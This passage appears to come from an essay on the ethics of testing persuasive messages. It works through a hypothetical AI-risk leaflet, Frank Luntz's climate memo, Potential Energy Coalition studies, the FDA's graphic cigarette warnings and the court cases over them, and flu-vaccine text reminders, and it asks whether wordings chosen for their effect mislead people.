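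These views differ less than one might expect when applied to a message about AI. The readers are adults forming a political opinion, and none of the usual reasons for lifting the presumption against manipulation applies to them, such as that they are playing a game or have hidden a bomb. Susser and colleagues think people may put up with some interference in their shopping but should want less of it in politics, where deciding for oneself matters more. So a realistic defence of manipulating these readers would have to argue that other considerations outweigh the wrong.

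People who expect AI to cause human extinction can argue that, if the danger is real, a law that reduces it even slightly could save billions of lives, which makes a misleading average in a leaflet seem trivial. The argument is worth taking seriously, because anyone who accepts that the interrogator may manipulate the terrorist has accepted that saving enough lives can outweigh the wrong. The remaining question is whether the AI case is similar enough.

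The interrogator's case differs from Mara's in several ways. The interrogator knows that there is a bomb, whereas AI groups are asking the public to judge whether there is one and how big it is. Manipulating people about that question damages the process that might show the groups are mistaken. The interrogator also has no honest alternative, while Mara could use wording C, which has two points less lift than B. And the interrogator manipulates the person who created the danger, while Mara's readers have done nothing. Some people think that the weak may use tricks against the strong, and most AI safety groups are tiny next to the AI companies, but that view wouldn't justify tricking the public, who are the ones reading the leaflet.

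The size of the stakes also does less for the argument than it seems to. Let $V$ be the value of getting a good law, $g$ the amount by which a misleading wording raises the chance of getting it, $q$ the chance that somebody exposes the group, and $d$ the amount by which exposure would lower the chance of the law. Let $M$ stand for the moral cost of manipulating people. The net value of using the misleading wording instead of the honest one is then

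$$V(g - qd) - M$$

When $V$ is enormous, $M$ hardly matters, as the argument from high stakes says. But $V$ multiplies the loss as well as the gain, so higher stakes also give a campaigner more reason to fear losing the law in a scandal. Whether the misleading wording helps depends on whether $g$ is greater than $qd$, however large $V$ is. Suppose that B's extra two points of support raise the chance of the law by a tenth of a percentage point, and that a newspaper story about a group that knew its readers were misunderstanding B would lower the chance by two points. Then the misleading wording does more harm than good if the chance of exposure is above 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the gain is probably small, since even professionally made campaign advertisements in the Swayable experiments shifted votes by only a point or two.

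The formula leaves out the possibility that the group is wrong about the law. Opponents of AI regulation also think the stakes are very high, because they expect AI to cure diseases and a restrictive law to delay those cures for years. If high stakes justify misleading the public, they justify it for both sides, and then voters can't tell which side had the better reasons.

Manipulating the public might still be right, as it is for the interrogator, if a catastrophe were close and well established, if no honest message could work in time, and if exposure were unlikely or would come too late to do harm. But a group that believes it is in that position is assuming a lot, and it can't claim that an honest wording doesn't work until it has tested one against the misleading wording.

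## Climate campaigns, where both sides tested their words

People often complain both that somebody chose a tested message for its effect and that the message was untrue. Climate change is a good subject for separating these complaints, because campaigners for and against climate policy both tested their words, and the science is now clear enough to judge whether what they said was true.

### The Luntz memo

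Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, wrote a memo on the environment that circulated among the party's leaders in 2002 and leaked the following year. He thought the environment was probably the issue on which Republicans were most vulnerable. Much of his advice was about seeming to care. He told Republicans to talk about parks, call themselves conservationists rather than environmentalists, and convince people of their sincerity before arguing about any regulation.

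Luntz advised Republicans to say "climate change" instead of "global warming" because it was less frightening. One focus group participant had told him that climate change "sounds like you're going from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale". He also reported that voters believed scientists disagreed about global warming, and that their views would change if they came to think the question was settled. He therefore told Republicans to keep making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Halperin (2013), who quotes this passage, describes it as a plan to deny that climate change was happening. Luntz's advice was subtler than that and harder to refute, since a politician who followed it only had to say that the experts hadn't made up their minds.

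"The words on these pages are tested - they work!" Luntz assured his readers, but he gave little evidence. He claimed that more than 70% of the nation preferred Republican environmental positions when they were explained correctly, but he didn't describe the sample or the incorrect explanation. In *Frank Luntz*, a 2006 Frontline interview, he recalled sleepless nights spent on focus group tapes and writing exercises. Focus groups can show what a phrase brings to mind, but they have no comparison group, so Luntz couldn't have known how much better "climate change" worked than "global warming", or whether it worked better at all.

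He told Frontline that the paragraph on scientific uncertainty was his. He said the science had been uncertain in 1997 and 1998, when he did most of the work, and that his job had been to communicate things as they were. He said he would no longer include the paragraph. But when the interviewer asked whether people who still called the science uncertain were on the wrong path, he said no, because "I'm a language guy; I'm not a policy guy."

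The dates don't help him much. The memo mentions a decision that President Bush made in November 2001, so Luntz or his firm revised at least part of it then or later. In a line that Halperin also quotes, Luntz wrote that the scientific debate was closing against his side but that there was still a "window of opportunity to challenge the science". That is hard to read as a neutral report on the evidence. *America Misled* (2023), from the Center for Climate Change Communication, lists seven studies that found between 91% and 100% agreement among climate scientists. All of them came out after the memo, but the earliest, by Naomi Oreskes in 2004, covered papers published from 1993 to 2003.

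In 2019, Luntz told a committee of Senate Democrats that he had been wrong in 2001. According to *Darkness Into Light* (2019), he asked people to stop using what he had written "because it's not accurate today", which leaves open whether it was accurate when he wrote it. In *Testimony of Dr. Frank I. Luntz* (2019), he described waking to a wildfire less than a mile from his home and offered to help the senators with their messages.

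Some of his advice resembled the memo's. He told the Democrats to replace "sustainability" with a "cleaner, safer, healthier world". He had told Frontline that this phrase came out of his research in 1995, and the memo had used it, in a slightly different order, in a model speech against regulation. Eos' *Senate Dems Seek Guidance on Climate Messaging from Republicans* reports that he also recommended a "no-regrets strategy", in which the country gets cleaner air and new jobs even if the scientists are wrong. The memo had suggested a "zero-regrets" argument too, for funding research as an alternative to regulation. Both sides could use these phrases because the wording doesn't commit the speaker to any particular policy.

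### What the Potential Energy Coalition measured

The Potential Energy Coalition, a non-profit marketing organisation that wants more action on climate change, ran far better tests than Luntz did. In 2023, it worked with the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and other partners to survey about 58,000 people in 23 countries. Hadwen (2023) notes in *Review of "Later is Too Late" report produced by Potential Energy Coalition* that the respondents belonged to an online panel and chose to take part.

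The study is best known for finding that protecting the planet for the next generation was 12 times more popular than creating jobs as a reason to act. Shetty (2024), in *Love For Future Generations Motivates People to Support Climate Action*, reports this alongside a randomised trial, and the two results are easy to confuse. The figure of 12 describes which reasons people favoured, while the trial measured the effect of reading a message. Some people read a short narrative and a control group read nothing. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late* reports lifts of 11 points for a narrative about urgency and future generations, 7 for one about making polluters accountable, and 3 for one about progress so far. The generational narrative was the most effective in every country and also beat the messages about economic opportunity, but these lifts don't suggest a twelve-to-one advantage.

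The 11-point lift counts only people who gave the top answer on a five-point scale of support for government action, so it includes someone who moved from four to five but not someone who moved from one to four. Since 77% of respondents already agreed that their government should do "whatever it takes", the narrative may mainly have strengthened existing support. According to Vattenfall's *The messages that make people want action on climate change*, the narrative also told readers that "we need immediate action on climate change, because later is too late". The outcome measure was support for much the same thing, so some people may have been repeating what they had just read.

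The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the coalition's newest study, which came out in June 2026 (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026). It began with focus groups of 133 people who believed in climate change but were only somewhat worried about it. About 42,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Canada then answered a survey, and another 41,100 took part in a randomised trial of eleven narratives against a control group. Messages about the consequences of climate change were about twice as effective as messages about jobs and innovation. In France, a message about health risks raised support by 15 points. In the United States, a message about the effects of an overheating planet raised it by 9 points, while one about energy innovation had no statistically significant effect.

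A separate test had people choose between a message for climate action and the strongest message against it, that climate limits mean higher bills for families. This is closer to real politics than a survey in which people hear only one side. The climate messages won 57% of the time. The message about future generations was tested again here and won 62% of the time in Canada.

The results for individual countries and political groups need more caution. With about 6,500 people per country split into twelve groups, roughly 540 people in Italy read each message. If a third of them lean right, that is 180 people, and the difference from the control group on a yes-or-no question would have a standard error of about 5 points. The Rockefeller Foundation highlights a 20-point gain among right-leaning Italians from a message against corporate greed, the largest right-leaning response in the study.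 Because that gain is the largest of 198 results, from eleven messages, six countries and three policy questions, it is subject to the winner's curse and probably overstates the true effect.

The trial didn't test the advice to drop "net zero", since none of its eleven narratives was about net zero. The advice is based instead on the survey, where "achieving net zero" came last among nine environmental priorities in all six countries. That ranking shows that few people think the goal is pressing, but not that the phrase reduces support. The foundation adds that messages emphasising net zero "consistently underperformed" but gives no figure for them. Potential Energy Coalition's *Talk like a human* (2024) has better evidence that people don't understand climate targets. It reports that support for net zero by 2040 was the same as for net zero by 2050, and that people around the world thought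 the UN's safe limit for warming was 4°C, when the real targets are 1.5°C and 2°C.

### New words and new reasons

Potential Energy Coalition's *A broader audience & greater impact* (2026) recommends saying "pollution" instead of "emissions" and "fairness" instead of "equity". These swaps change only the vocabulary, so a campaign that makes them has to check that people still understand what it is talking about. Talking about asthma or insurance premiums instead of a temperature target gives people a different reason to act, and the campaign then has to check that the new reason is true and that its policies would address it.

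The health message easily passes the first check, because burning fossil fuels does cause respiratory illness. The message about household costs is less certain to pass. Alok Sharma, who presided over the UN climate summit in Glasgow, praised the 2026 study but said that expanding clean energy has to come with lower energy bills. If bills don't fall, campaigners who promised cheaper energy will have won support for a policy that didn't deliver it.

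Hatch (2024) explains in *One meme to rule them all* that "pollution" appeals as a climate message because people already understand pollution and dislike it. But the Potential Energy Coalition also found that Americans' leading explanation for climate change is plastics, and that about half of them think recycling can help. Someone who believes this and hears that pollution is overheating the planet may well conclude that she was right about plastics. The coalition's fuller wording, "carbon pollution from fossil fuels", would correct her, but a slogan about fighting pollution would not. If she then supports climate action more strongly, she counts as a success in the test whether or not the message corrected her mistake.

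The word "ban" raises the same problem, and here it matters more for policy. In the 2023 study, proposals framed with "mandate", "ban" or "phaseout" had nine points less support on average. Hatch gives the example of gas in the home, where only half the public would consider a ban on gas appliances and heating, but 70% supported making builders install "the latest clean technology". A rule for builders might not affect existing boilers, in which case people were sensibly judging a milder policy. But if the latest clean technology means no gas, some of the extra 20 points may come from people who didn't realise what they were supporting. A comprehension test could show how many.

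Some of the coalition's model sentences would also fail a minimum standard of accuracy. One is that experts expect the Inflation Reduction Act, the US climate law of 2022, to cause a 40% reduction in toxic air and carbon pollution in ten years. The well-known 40% forecasts were for the fall in greenhouse gas emissions between 2005 and 2030. Part of that fall had happened before Congress passed the law, and forecasters expected more of it to happen even without the law.

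The coalition also replaced "We have a net zero target by 2040" with the claim that if we reduce pollution by 10% every year, "we can end climate change before it's too late for our kids". The new wording is clearer than "net zero", an accurate phrase that few people understand, but it promises too much. Cutting emissions by 10% a year still leaves about a third of them after ten years. Scientists expect warming to stop only when carbon dioxide emissions reach roughly net zero, and even then temperatures would stay high for a very long time.

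Testing has also made climate messages more restrained. The Potential Energy Coalition advises campaigners not to exaggerate, because "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" worked well only on people who were already alarmed. "The crisis is here, act now" also reduced support among conservatives. In the earlier model's terms, lift and accuracy were probably positively correlated across those drafts, at least for conservatives.

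### What testing gains, and for whom

Neither Luntz nor the coalition has shown how many votes or laws its wording produced. The best figures on the value of testing come from Hewitt and colleagues' archive of campaign advertising experiments, all for Democratic or left-leaning campaigns. An advertisement one standard deviation better than average was about 51% more persuasive, but the average effect was small. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* puts effects in the survey at about 100 times those in the field, so a gain of 1.5 points on a survey panel would be about 0.015 points among real voters. The factor for climate messages may differ, but it would be unreasonable to expect 11 points outside the survey.

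The benefit of testing depends heavily on a campaign's budget. Hewitt and colleagues assume in their simulations that a vote costs $200 in advertising, that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and that each person in a test costs $2.50. A campaign with $1 million that makes five advertisements and tests each on 1,000 people would have $912,500 left for airtime. The best of five advertisements averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which makes it about 59% better than average. If the test identified it perfectly, the campaign would win nearly 7,300 votes, compared with about 4,900 if it made one advertisement and tested nothing. With a budget of $100,000, making and perfectly testing five advertisements would win only about 100 votes, compared with 425 for one untested advertisement. Even a perfect test of two advertisements would barely break even.

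Real tests are noisier than this, but the difference between rich and poor campaigns remains, and Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments increase the influence of money in elections. Testing is also becoming routine. Swayable, which ran the experiments, worked for Democrats in 20% of the closest House races in 2018 and 56% in 2022. The company says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

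The coalition partly offsets this advantage by publishing its guides, which small groups can use without paying for tests. But the advice may not hold in a different setting. Of the features that Hewitt and colleagues checked, only pushiness gave a consistent result across elections, and it predicted how much people liked a candidate but not how they would vote. Lists of winning words can also conflict. The Potential Energy Coalition warns that "global warming" sounds pleasant ("Who doesn't want to be warm?"), while Luntz thought it sounded catastrophic.

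### Crafted talk

Campaigns usually run these tests after they have decided what they want. The political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro think politicians use polls the same way. In *Politicians Don't Pander*, they compared polls with the records of recent presidents and found that public opinion had less and less influence on policy, even though presidents polled constantly. Bill Clinton's strategist Dick Morris, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, said Clinton used polls "as often as he breathes".

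Jacobs and Shapiro reconcile the two with the idea of "crafted talk". Politicians settle on a policy for their own reasons, then use polls and focus groups to find words that will win support for it. Holian, a political scientist, summarises the result as moderate, appealing phrases for policies that are sometimes more extreme than the public would otherwise contemplate. In a passage that National Review quotes, Jacobs and Shapiro say that politicians want to "simulate responsiveness", so that voters hear their own words repeated and assume somebody has listened to them. They would prefer politicians to follow public opinion more, and think it odd that a democracy uses "pander" as an insult.

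Luntz's memo fits this description closely. He warned that voters disliked talk of rolling back environmental regulations. He mostly advised Republicans to describe the same aims as common sense and local control, though he added that they needed to be for something positive. Democrats received similar advice. The Washington Times (2009) reported that a memo from pollster Stan Greenberg's firm, based on twelve focus groups, advised them to play down global warming, talk about the economy, and stop saying "cap-and-trade", the name of the policy they were trying to pass.

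The charge of simulated responsiveness is weaker against the Potential Energy Coalition. Voters expect politicians to represent them, but nobody expects a climate charity to change its mind about the climate because of a poll. Jacobs and Shapiro's definition of manipulation, however, can apply to anyone. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they define it as moving people to opinions they would not hold if they had the best available information and analysis. By this definition, a tested message that brings people closer to an informed opinion isn't manipulative, even if somebody chose it cynically.

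### The defence that testing is a way of listening

Campaigners reply that testing shows them what voters care about. The Potential Energy Coalition prints the answers people give to standard climate messages. They say "Maybe. But won't that take 100 years" when told that sea levels are rising, and "Huh?" when told that the country must decarbonize to reach net zero by 2040. Patrick Ruffini, whose firm did fieldwork for the 2026 study, concludes that a campaign has to broaden its language if it wants broader support.

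The strongest evidence for this defence is that testing didn't lead the coalition away from its own reasons. Greenberg's focus groups had suggested that Democrats should approach the climate indirectly, through the economy. In the coalition's trials, it worked better to talk about climate change itself and the harm it will do to people's children, an approach the coalition's head, John Marshall, calls the front door. Those concerns are presumably why most climate campaigners became campaigners, so they didn't have to pretend to be interested in jobs.

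But a test can also hide differences in what people care about. The Energy Mix describes a poll by Milken and Harris in which a message about attracting businesses, creating jobs and reducing costs did best among people who deny climate science. Among everyone else, only 23% chose it, against 44% for one about renewable energy and sustainable transport. A campaign that keeps only the overall winner will drop the message that worked best with deniers.

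Listening to persuade is also different from listening to learn. The 2024 guide advises campaigners to say "it's not political". Many voters are tired of partisanship, but the guide recommends the phrase because it "immediately lowers people's defenses". And a campaign for new energy laws is political in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Whether only truth separates the two campaigns

The two campaigns use similar methods. Luntz told Republicans to describe the costs of regulation through "moms and dads" on tight budgets, and the coalition tells campaigners to talk about people rather than concepts. Both also treat belief in scientific agreement as the belief that matters most. Luntz predicted that voters would change their views if they learned that scientists agreed, and the coalition made scientific agreement one of its two basic messages. Randomised trials measure persuasiveness better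 than focus groups do, but they work just as well for false messages as for true ones.

The coalition's rule against exaggeration doesn't clearly distinguish it from Luntz either. The guide says that the truth "is motivating enough" and supports this with results on what persuades conservatives. It doesn't say what to do if an exaggerated message tests better. If campaigners would then exaggerate, the account of manipulation as carelessness applies to them as well as to Luntz.

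The obvious difference is that scientists did agree about climate change. The coalition's claim of "complete" consensus slightly overstates studies that range from 91% to 100%, but it is much closer to the truth than Luntz's message was. If this is the only difference that matters, the problem with the memo was its inaccuracy, not the testing. A Republican who came up with the uncertainty message without focus groups would have misled the public just as badly. Luntz's other famous suggestion, the term "climate change", supports this view. He chose it for its effect, but it is accurate, scientists use it, and it is hard to name a false belief it caused.

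A useful rule has to restrain people who are wrong and don't know it. A rule that permits any testing as long as the message is true fails to do this, because campaigners generally think their message is true. Luntz told Frontline that he had been eager to work against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because he sincerely thought it was a bad agreement, and that he had described the science as it stood.

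Luntz's own reasoning suggests a better check. He expected his message to work only while voters didn't know that scientists agreed, so he advised Republicans to keep the question open. Before publishing the message that tested best, a group can ask whether it would still persuade as well if readers knew everything relevant that the group knows. The group can measure this by showing some respondents the message alone and others the message with the missing facts. The coalition's message about scientific agreement would pass. "The latest clean technology" might not, if people learned that it meant no gas, and the sentence about a 40% reduction might fail too. The check applies to each message rather than to a whole campaign, and some of the coalition's messages do worse on it than Luntz's "climate change".

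The check still depends on what the group thinks it knows, so someone outside the group has to verify the facts. Climate campaigners can turn to a large body of scientists who agree with each other. Groups that warn of extinction from AI can't do this for their main claim, because researchers disagree widely about it. They can have outsiders check smaller claims, such as what those researchers said, what happened in a particular incident, or what a proposed law would require. The disagreement among researchers is also a relevant fact, so a warning about AI passes the check only if it still persuades people who have heard about that disagreement.

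## Cigarette warnings tested for understanding and vaccine reminders tested for uptake

Doctors agree that smoking kills people and that flu vaccines protect them, so health agencies that test messages rarely have to worry that their main claim is false. They still have to decide what to measure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco in the United States, has twice chosen pictures to go on cigarette packs. It wanted the first set to make people quit and the second to inform them, and the two sets were very different. The researchers who tested flu vaccine reminders measured only whether patients got the shot, not what they intended or knew.

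### Pictures chosen for the reaction they caused

In 2009, Congress wrote nine new warnings for cigarette packs, including "Cigarettes are addictive" and "Smoking can kill you", and told the FDA to add colour pictures. The FDA considered 36 images and ran an online study of 18,000 people, according to *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012), the D.C. Circuit ruling that struck the pictures down. A control group saw the new sentences in the format of the old warnings, on the side of the pack. The other participants saw a sentence with a picture and the quitting hotline 1-800-QUIT-NOW. The FDA asked whether people intended to quit or stay away from cigarettes, what they knew about the risks, and how the warning made them feel, including whether they felt "depressed", "discouraged" or "afraid".

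The FDA gave particular weight to these reactions when it picked the final nine warnings in 2011, reasoning that smokers who react strongly to a warning are more likely to have read it and thought about it. One picture showed a man smoking through a hole in his throat. Others showed a body on an autopsy table, a crying woman, and a man in a T-shirt with the words "I QUIT".

Five tobacco companies sued over their right not to speak, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them two to one. American courts readily let the government make a business print information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". For anything else, the government must show that the requirement directly advances an important goal.

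The majority decided that the pictures were not purely factual and called them "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion". It said the pictures of the crying woman and the man in the T-shirt gave no information about what smoking does to health. It also said people might take the picture of the man with the hole in his throat to mean that smokers commonly need this operation, when the FDA had meant it to illustrate addiction.

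So the FDA had to show that the pictures would achieve its stated goal of reducing the number of Americans who smoke. It had almost no evidence that they would. Its study recorded people's intentions after they had seen the pictures once. Smoking in Canada had fallen from 24% to 21% around the time that pictures appeared on packs there, but Canada had also raised cigarette taxes and restricted smoking in public. The FDA itself estimated that the pictures would cut the US smoking rate by 0.088%, and it conceded that this could not be distinguished from zero. Its lawyers then argued that the goal was to communicate the risks effectively. The judges asked, "'effective' in what sense?" Anyone who runs a message test should be able to answer that question.

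The agency chose the pictures largely for the feelings they caused. It defended them by saying they would reduce smoking, but it hadn't measured whether they did. The judges disliked the pictures' appeal to emotion, but might still have allowed them with better evidence that they helped people quit.

Judge Judith Rogers dissented. She thought a picture could be factual, emotive and persuasive at once, since people who grasp what smoking does to the body are likely to be upset and want to stop. She also read each picture together with its sentence. The man with the hole in his throat, shown next to "Cigarettes are addictive", is somebody who couldn't stop even after cancer surgery, and the government's lawyer had told the court that half of patients with head and neck cancer keep smoking. She argued that if strong feeling disqualified a warning, the more dangerous a product was, the less freedom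 the government would have to describe it.

Rogers seems right about emotion in general. But a picture of a diseased lung upsets people by showing them something about smoking, while a picture of a crying woman upsets them because people respond to tears. A test that measures only how strongly people react can't distinguish the two, so the majority had reason to be suspicious of pictures chosen this way. The D.C. Circuit objected to making tobacco companies carry the message on every pack. It did not hold that frightening people is manipulative, and it said that nobody doubts the government's right to use shock and shame in its own campaigns against smoking.

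### Warnings that had to teach something new

The FDA started again with *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2020), whose stated goal is "greater public understanding" of what smoking does. The agency says outright that getting people to quit is not the purpose of the rule.

The FDA began with the medical evidence. A 2014 report by the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, had added eleven diseases to the more than forty health effects that earlier reports attributed to smoking or secondhand smoke. The FDA therefore excluded drafts that went beyond the science before any testing began, which is the purpose of an accuracy floor. It then showed 2,505 people either one of fifteen new sentences or one of the nine that Congress had written. Few of those who saw one of Congress's sentences found it new.

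The main study had 9,760 participants and compared sixteen new warnings, each a sentence with a picture, against the four text warnings that American packs have carried since the 1980s. The FDA decided in advance that a new warning had to beat the old ones both on whether people said the information was new to them and on whether they said they had learned something. Thirteen passed, and the FDA proposed them all. After public comment and a further review, it kept eleven.

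The new goal changed the pictures and the words. A medical illustrator drew each condition as it typically looks, with nothing else in the picture, and the new warnings left out the hotline number. The table compares the sentences.

| Congress's warning, used in 2011 | The FDA's version in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Cigarettes cause cancer | Smoking causes head and neck cancer; Smoking causes bladder cancer, which can lead to bloody urine |
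| Cigarettes cause strokes and heart disease | Smoking can cause heart disease and strokes by clogging arteries |
| Cigarettes cause fatal lung disease | Smoking causes COPD, a lung disease that can be fatal |
| Smoking during pregnancy can harm your baby | Smoking during pregnancy stunts fetal growth |
| Tobacco smoke can harm your children | Unchanged |
| Tobacco smoke causes fatal lung disease in nonsmokers | Unchanged |
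| Cigarettes are addictive | Dropped |
| Smoking can kill you | Dropped |
| Quitting smoking now greatly reduces serious risks to your health | Dropped |
| (none) | New warnings about erectile dysfunction, amputation, type 2 diabetes, and cataracts that can lead to blindness |

The new sentences are more specific, and most of them tell people things they probably didn't know. But the three that the FDA dropped are arguably the ones that matter most to somebody deciding whether to smoke. They did badly because people had already heard them. Rewarding new information makes some sense for a pack that a daily smoker may look at thousands of times a year, but it means choosing surprising facts over important ones that everybody knows.

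### How much the FDA's measures show about understanding

All eleven new warnings did better than the old ones on eight of the study's ten measures. The largest difference was in memory. Participants later had to pick out the warning they had seen from a set of four. Those who had seen an old warning were right 25.7% of the time, about the same as guessing, while those who had seen a new one were right 49.4% to 73.9% of the time, depending on the warning.

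The two measures that decided which warnings passed both rely on what people say about their own learning, and Graham and Coppock's experiments give some reason to distrust people's accounts of how a message has changed them. A bigger problem is that a false warning could do well on both measures. If packs carried a warning that smoking causes deafness in dogs, most people would say it was new to them, and many would say they had learned something. The FDA's rule works only because the agency had checked the science first.

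The study also included something closer to a comprehension test, which measured whether people believed, before and after seeing the warnings, that smoking causes the condition in question. A day or two later, belief had risen more with nine of the eleven new warnings than with the old ones, and for seven the difference remained after about seventeen days. The FDA hadn't expected two brief viewings to change beliefs, so it counted a change in a warning's favor but didn't require one. As a result, it adopted two warnings that had no detectable effect on the belief they were supposed to teach.

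Participants rated seven of the eleven new warnings as less factual than the old ones, although the great majority rated every warning as factual. The FDA attributes the lower ratings to people being sceptical of things they haven't heard before. If so, a sender who tested messages only for believability would keep repeating what the audience already thinks.

The tobacco companies and other critics correctly objected that the study couldn't show what the pictures contributed, because the new warnings were also worded differently, larger and more prominently placed. The FDA replied that Congress had ordered it to use pictures, so testing the sentences alone would have been a poor use of its money. It also cited other research on pictures, though several American studies had found that pictures added little when people already knew the fact.

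The rule the FDA used to select warnings matters more here than what its staff hoped the warnings would do. Under the 2020 rule, a picture that made thousands of people quit but taught them nothing would have failed. The agency may still care about quitting and have only stopped saying so after losing in court, and the people who run its tobacco programme presumably still hope that fewer people will smoke.

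### What the courts have said since

Tobacco companies sued over the second set of warnings too, and in 2022 a federal judge in Texas threw out the warnings, partly because viewers might interpret the pictures differently. The Fifth Circuit appeals court (2024) reversed his ruling. Its judges said that "emotional response to a statement is irrelevant to its truth", and that people would read each picture in light of the sentence beside it. They also distinguished the new pictures from the 2011 set, because the FDA meant the new ones literally and they resemble pictures in a medical textbook. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

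The companies had also complained that the warnings exaggerate the danger by concentrating on less common conditions. The Fifth Circuit replied that a consequence supported by scientific findings is still factual "even if exaggerated". That may be a workable legal standard, but readers also need to understand how common each condition is. A smoker could correctly learn from "Smoking causes bladder cancer" that smoking is a cause, yet wrongly think that half of all smokers get the disease, much as readers of wording B mistook an average for the typical view. The FDA could have asked people to estimate how many smokers in a hundred develop each condition.

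American cigarette packs still carry the old text warnings, although Congress meant the new ones, with pictures, to take effect by September 2012. In 2025, a federal judge in Georgia cancelled the rule requiring the pictures because the FDA had not disclosed key data while the public could still comment on the rule. The government has appealed. On 18 August 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld a separate order from Texas that postpones the rule. Judge Willett (2026), in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration*, wrote that Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA had required eleven, and that the FDA could not require warnings that were not on the list. In these rulings, neither court faulted the FDA for using disturbing pictures or for testing what people learn.

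### Reminders that a flu shot was "reserved for you"

Patients who mean to get a flu shot often don't get round to it, and reminding them by text costs almost nothing. *A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated* (Milkman, Patel and colleagues, 2021) tested 19 sets of messages on 47,306 people with upcoming appointments at two American health systems. One message invited patients to dedicate their shot to a loved one, another told a joke about the flu, another asked patients to protect other people, and some said that a shot was reserved for them.

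The messages raised vaccination by an average of 5% in relative terms, or roughly two extra vaccinations for every hundred patients. Milkman and colleagues report that messages did better when they sounded like something a doctor's office would send, and worse when they were surprising, casual or interactive. The most effective message reminded patients twice and said that the shot was reserved for them.

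The researchers checked patients' medical records for a vaccination, which is far more convincing evidence than a survey answer given minutes after reading a message. They therefore didn't need to ask patients anything. A university ethics board waived the usual consent requirement, so patients didn't know that anyone was comparing wordings.

Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders*, studied the winning phrase further. Some patients read "A flu shot has been reserved for you to receive at your appt tomorrow", while others read "Flu shots will be available at your appt tomorrow". Both groups also got a photograph of a vaccine vial, with the words "your flu dose" added for the first group. A third group got no message about the vaccine.

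| Message | Patients | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| "Reserved for you" | 3,375 | 34.6% |
| "Available" | 3,351 | 33.2% |
| None | 3,432 | 31.3% |

The reserved message clearly beat sending nothing. Its lead of 1.4 points over the plain message was not statistically significant, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of nearly 4. In the larger trial, though, the three messages that used the "reserved" phrase took the top three places out of 19. If all the messages were equally good, that would happen in about one trial in a thousand. Those three messages may have shared other features, such as a businesslike tone. The phrase probably helps a little, and a good part of the benefit may come from reminding people at all.

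The results also differed between white and Black patients. Among white patients, 36.2% of those who got the reserved message had the shot, compared with 31.2% of those who got no message. Among Black patients, the figures were 30.4% and 32.4%. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. The trial can't explain the difference, because nobody asked patients how they interpreted the message or whether they believed it.

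A second trial, with 689,693 customers of Walmart's pharmacies, produced a similar winner. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, the most effective of its 22 messages included ones that told customers a flu shot was "waiting" for them. All 22 worked better than sending nothing. Milkman and colleagues, who ran the trial, report an average gain of 2.0 percentage points and add that neither experts nor lay people predicted which message would win.

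According to *A guide to megastudies*, the organisers invited about a hundred behavioural scientists to submit designs, received more than thirty, and chose nine based on feasibility, overlap and expected impact. The guide doesn't list accuracy among the criteria. The ethics board or Walmart would presumably have refused an outright lie, but a slightly untrue phrase could easily have got through.

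### Whether "reserved for you" was true

Buttenheim and colleagues do not say whether any clinic put a dose aside. They chose the phrase because they thought it would make vaccination seem like the expected thing to do, give patients a sense that the dose was already theirs, and make them want to return a favour.

"Reserved" is a loose but fair description if the clinics had ordered enough vaccine for everyone with an appointment. If they only had a stock for whoever asked, it is false, and the photograph labelled "your flu dose" makes it worse by suggesting that a particular vial had been set aside for the patient.

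One could reply that this hardly matters, because nobody lost anything by believing the message. Patients who turned up could get a shot, which was probably all they cared about, and a flu shot is good for them.

But nobody could dispute the "available" version, and the researchers added "reserved" because they expected patients to respond to the difference. A patient who got the vaccine because she believed someone had taken the trouble to save her a dose may have acted on a false belief. The wrong is small, but it comes from a doctor's office, and people rely on what their doctors tell them about much more serious things. A clinic could easily avoid the problem by counting its appointments each evening and setting aside that many doses, which would make the winning message true.

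In *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence*, Patel, Fogel and colleagues (2022) texted employees of a health system a reserved date for COVID-19 vaccination. The health system had a vaccination policy with a deadline. After two weeks, compliance with the policy was 4.9 percentage points higher than in the control group. After four weeks, with the deadline close, the difference was no longer significant. The reservation got people vaccinated sooner, which is useful in an epidemic, but it didn't clearly change how many complied in the end.

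### Telling people about a vaccine's drawbacks

The flu trials measured only uptake, so they couldn't have detected a message that got people vaccinated but made them trust their doctors less. In *Transparent Communication About Negative Features of COVID-19 Vaccines Decreases Acceptance but Increases Trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) used experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes to measure both acceptance and trust. Some participants read a vague, reassuring description of a COVID-19 vaccine. Others read one that was open about the vaccine's features, which were favourable in some versions and unfavourable in others.

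People who learned of the vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't make people any more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

An agency that measured only acceptance would have cut the drawbacks from its message and never noticed the loss of trust. Even judged by uptake alone, that could be a mistake, depending on how much trust raises uptake later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting a drawback lowers uptake by 3 points now, and that the extra trust adds 1 point to each later vaccination campaign. The initial loss would be made up after three later campaigns. Nobody knows the real figures, and they can't be worked out from the experiments, which recorded what people said straight after reading, not what they did months later.

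If a vaccine has a serious drawback for some people, some of them are right to decline it, so it would also be wrong to count every vaccination lost through honesty as a harm. In a test of acceptance, a person who has understood the risks and said no counts as a failure.

### Whether health agencies should persuade at all

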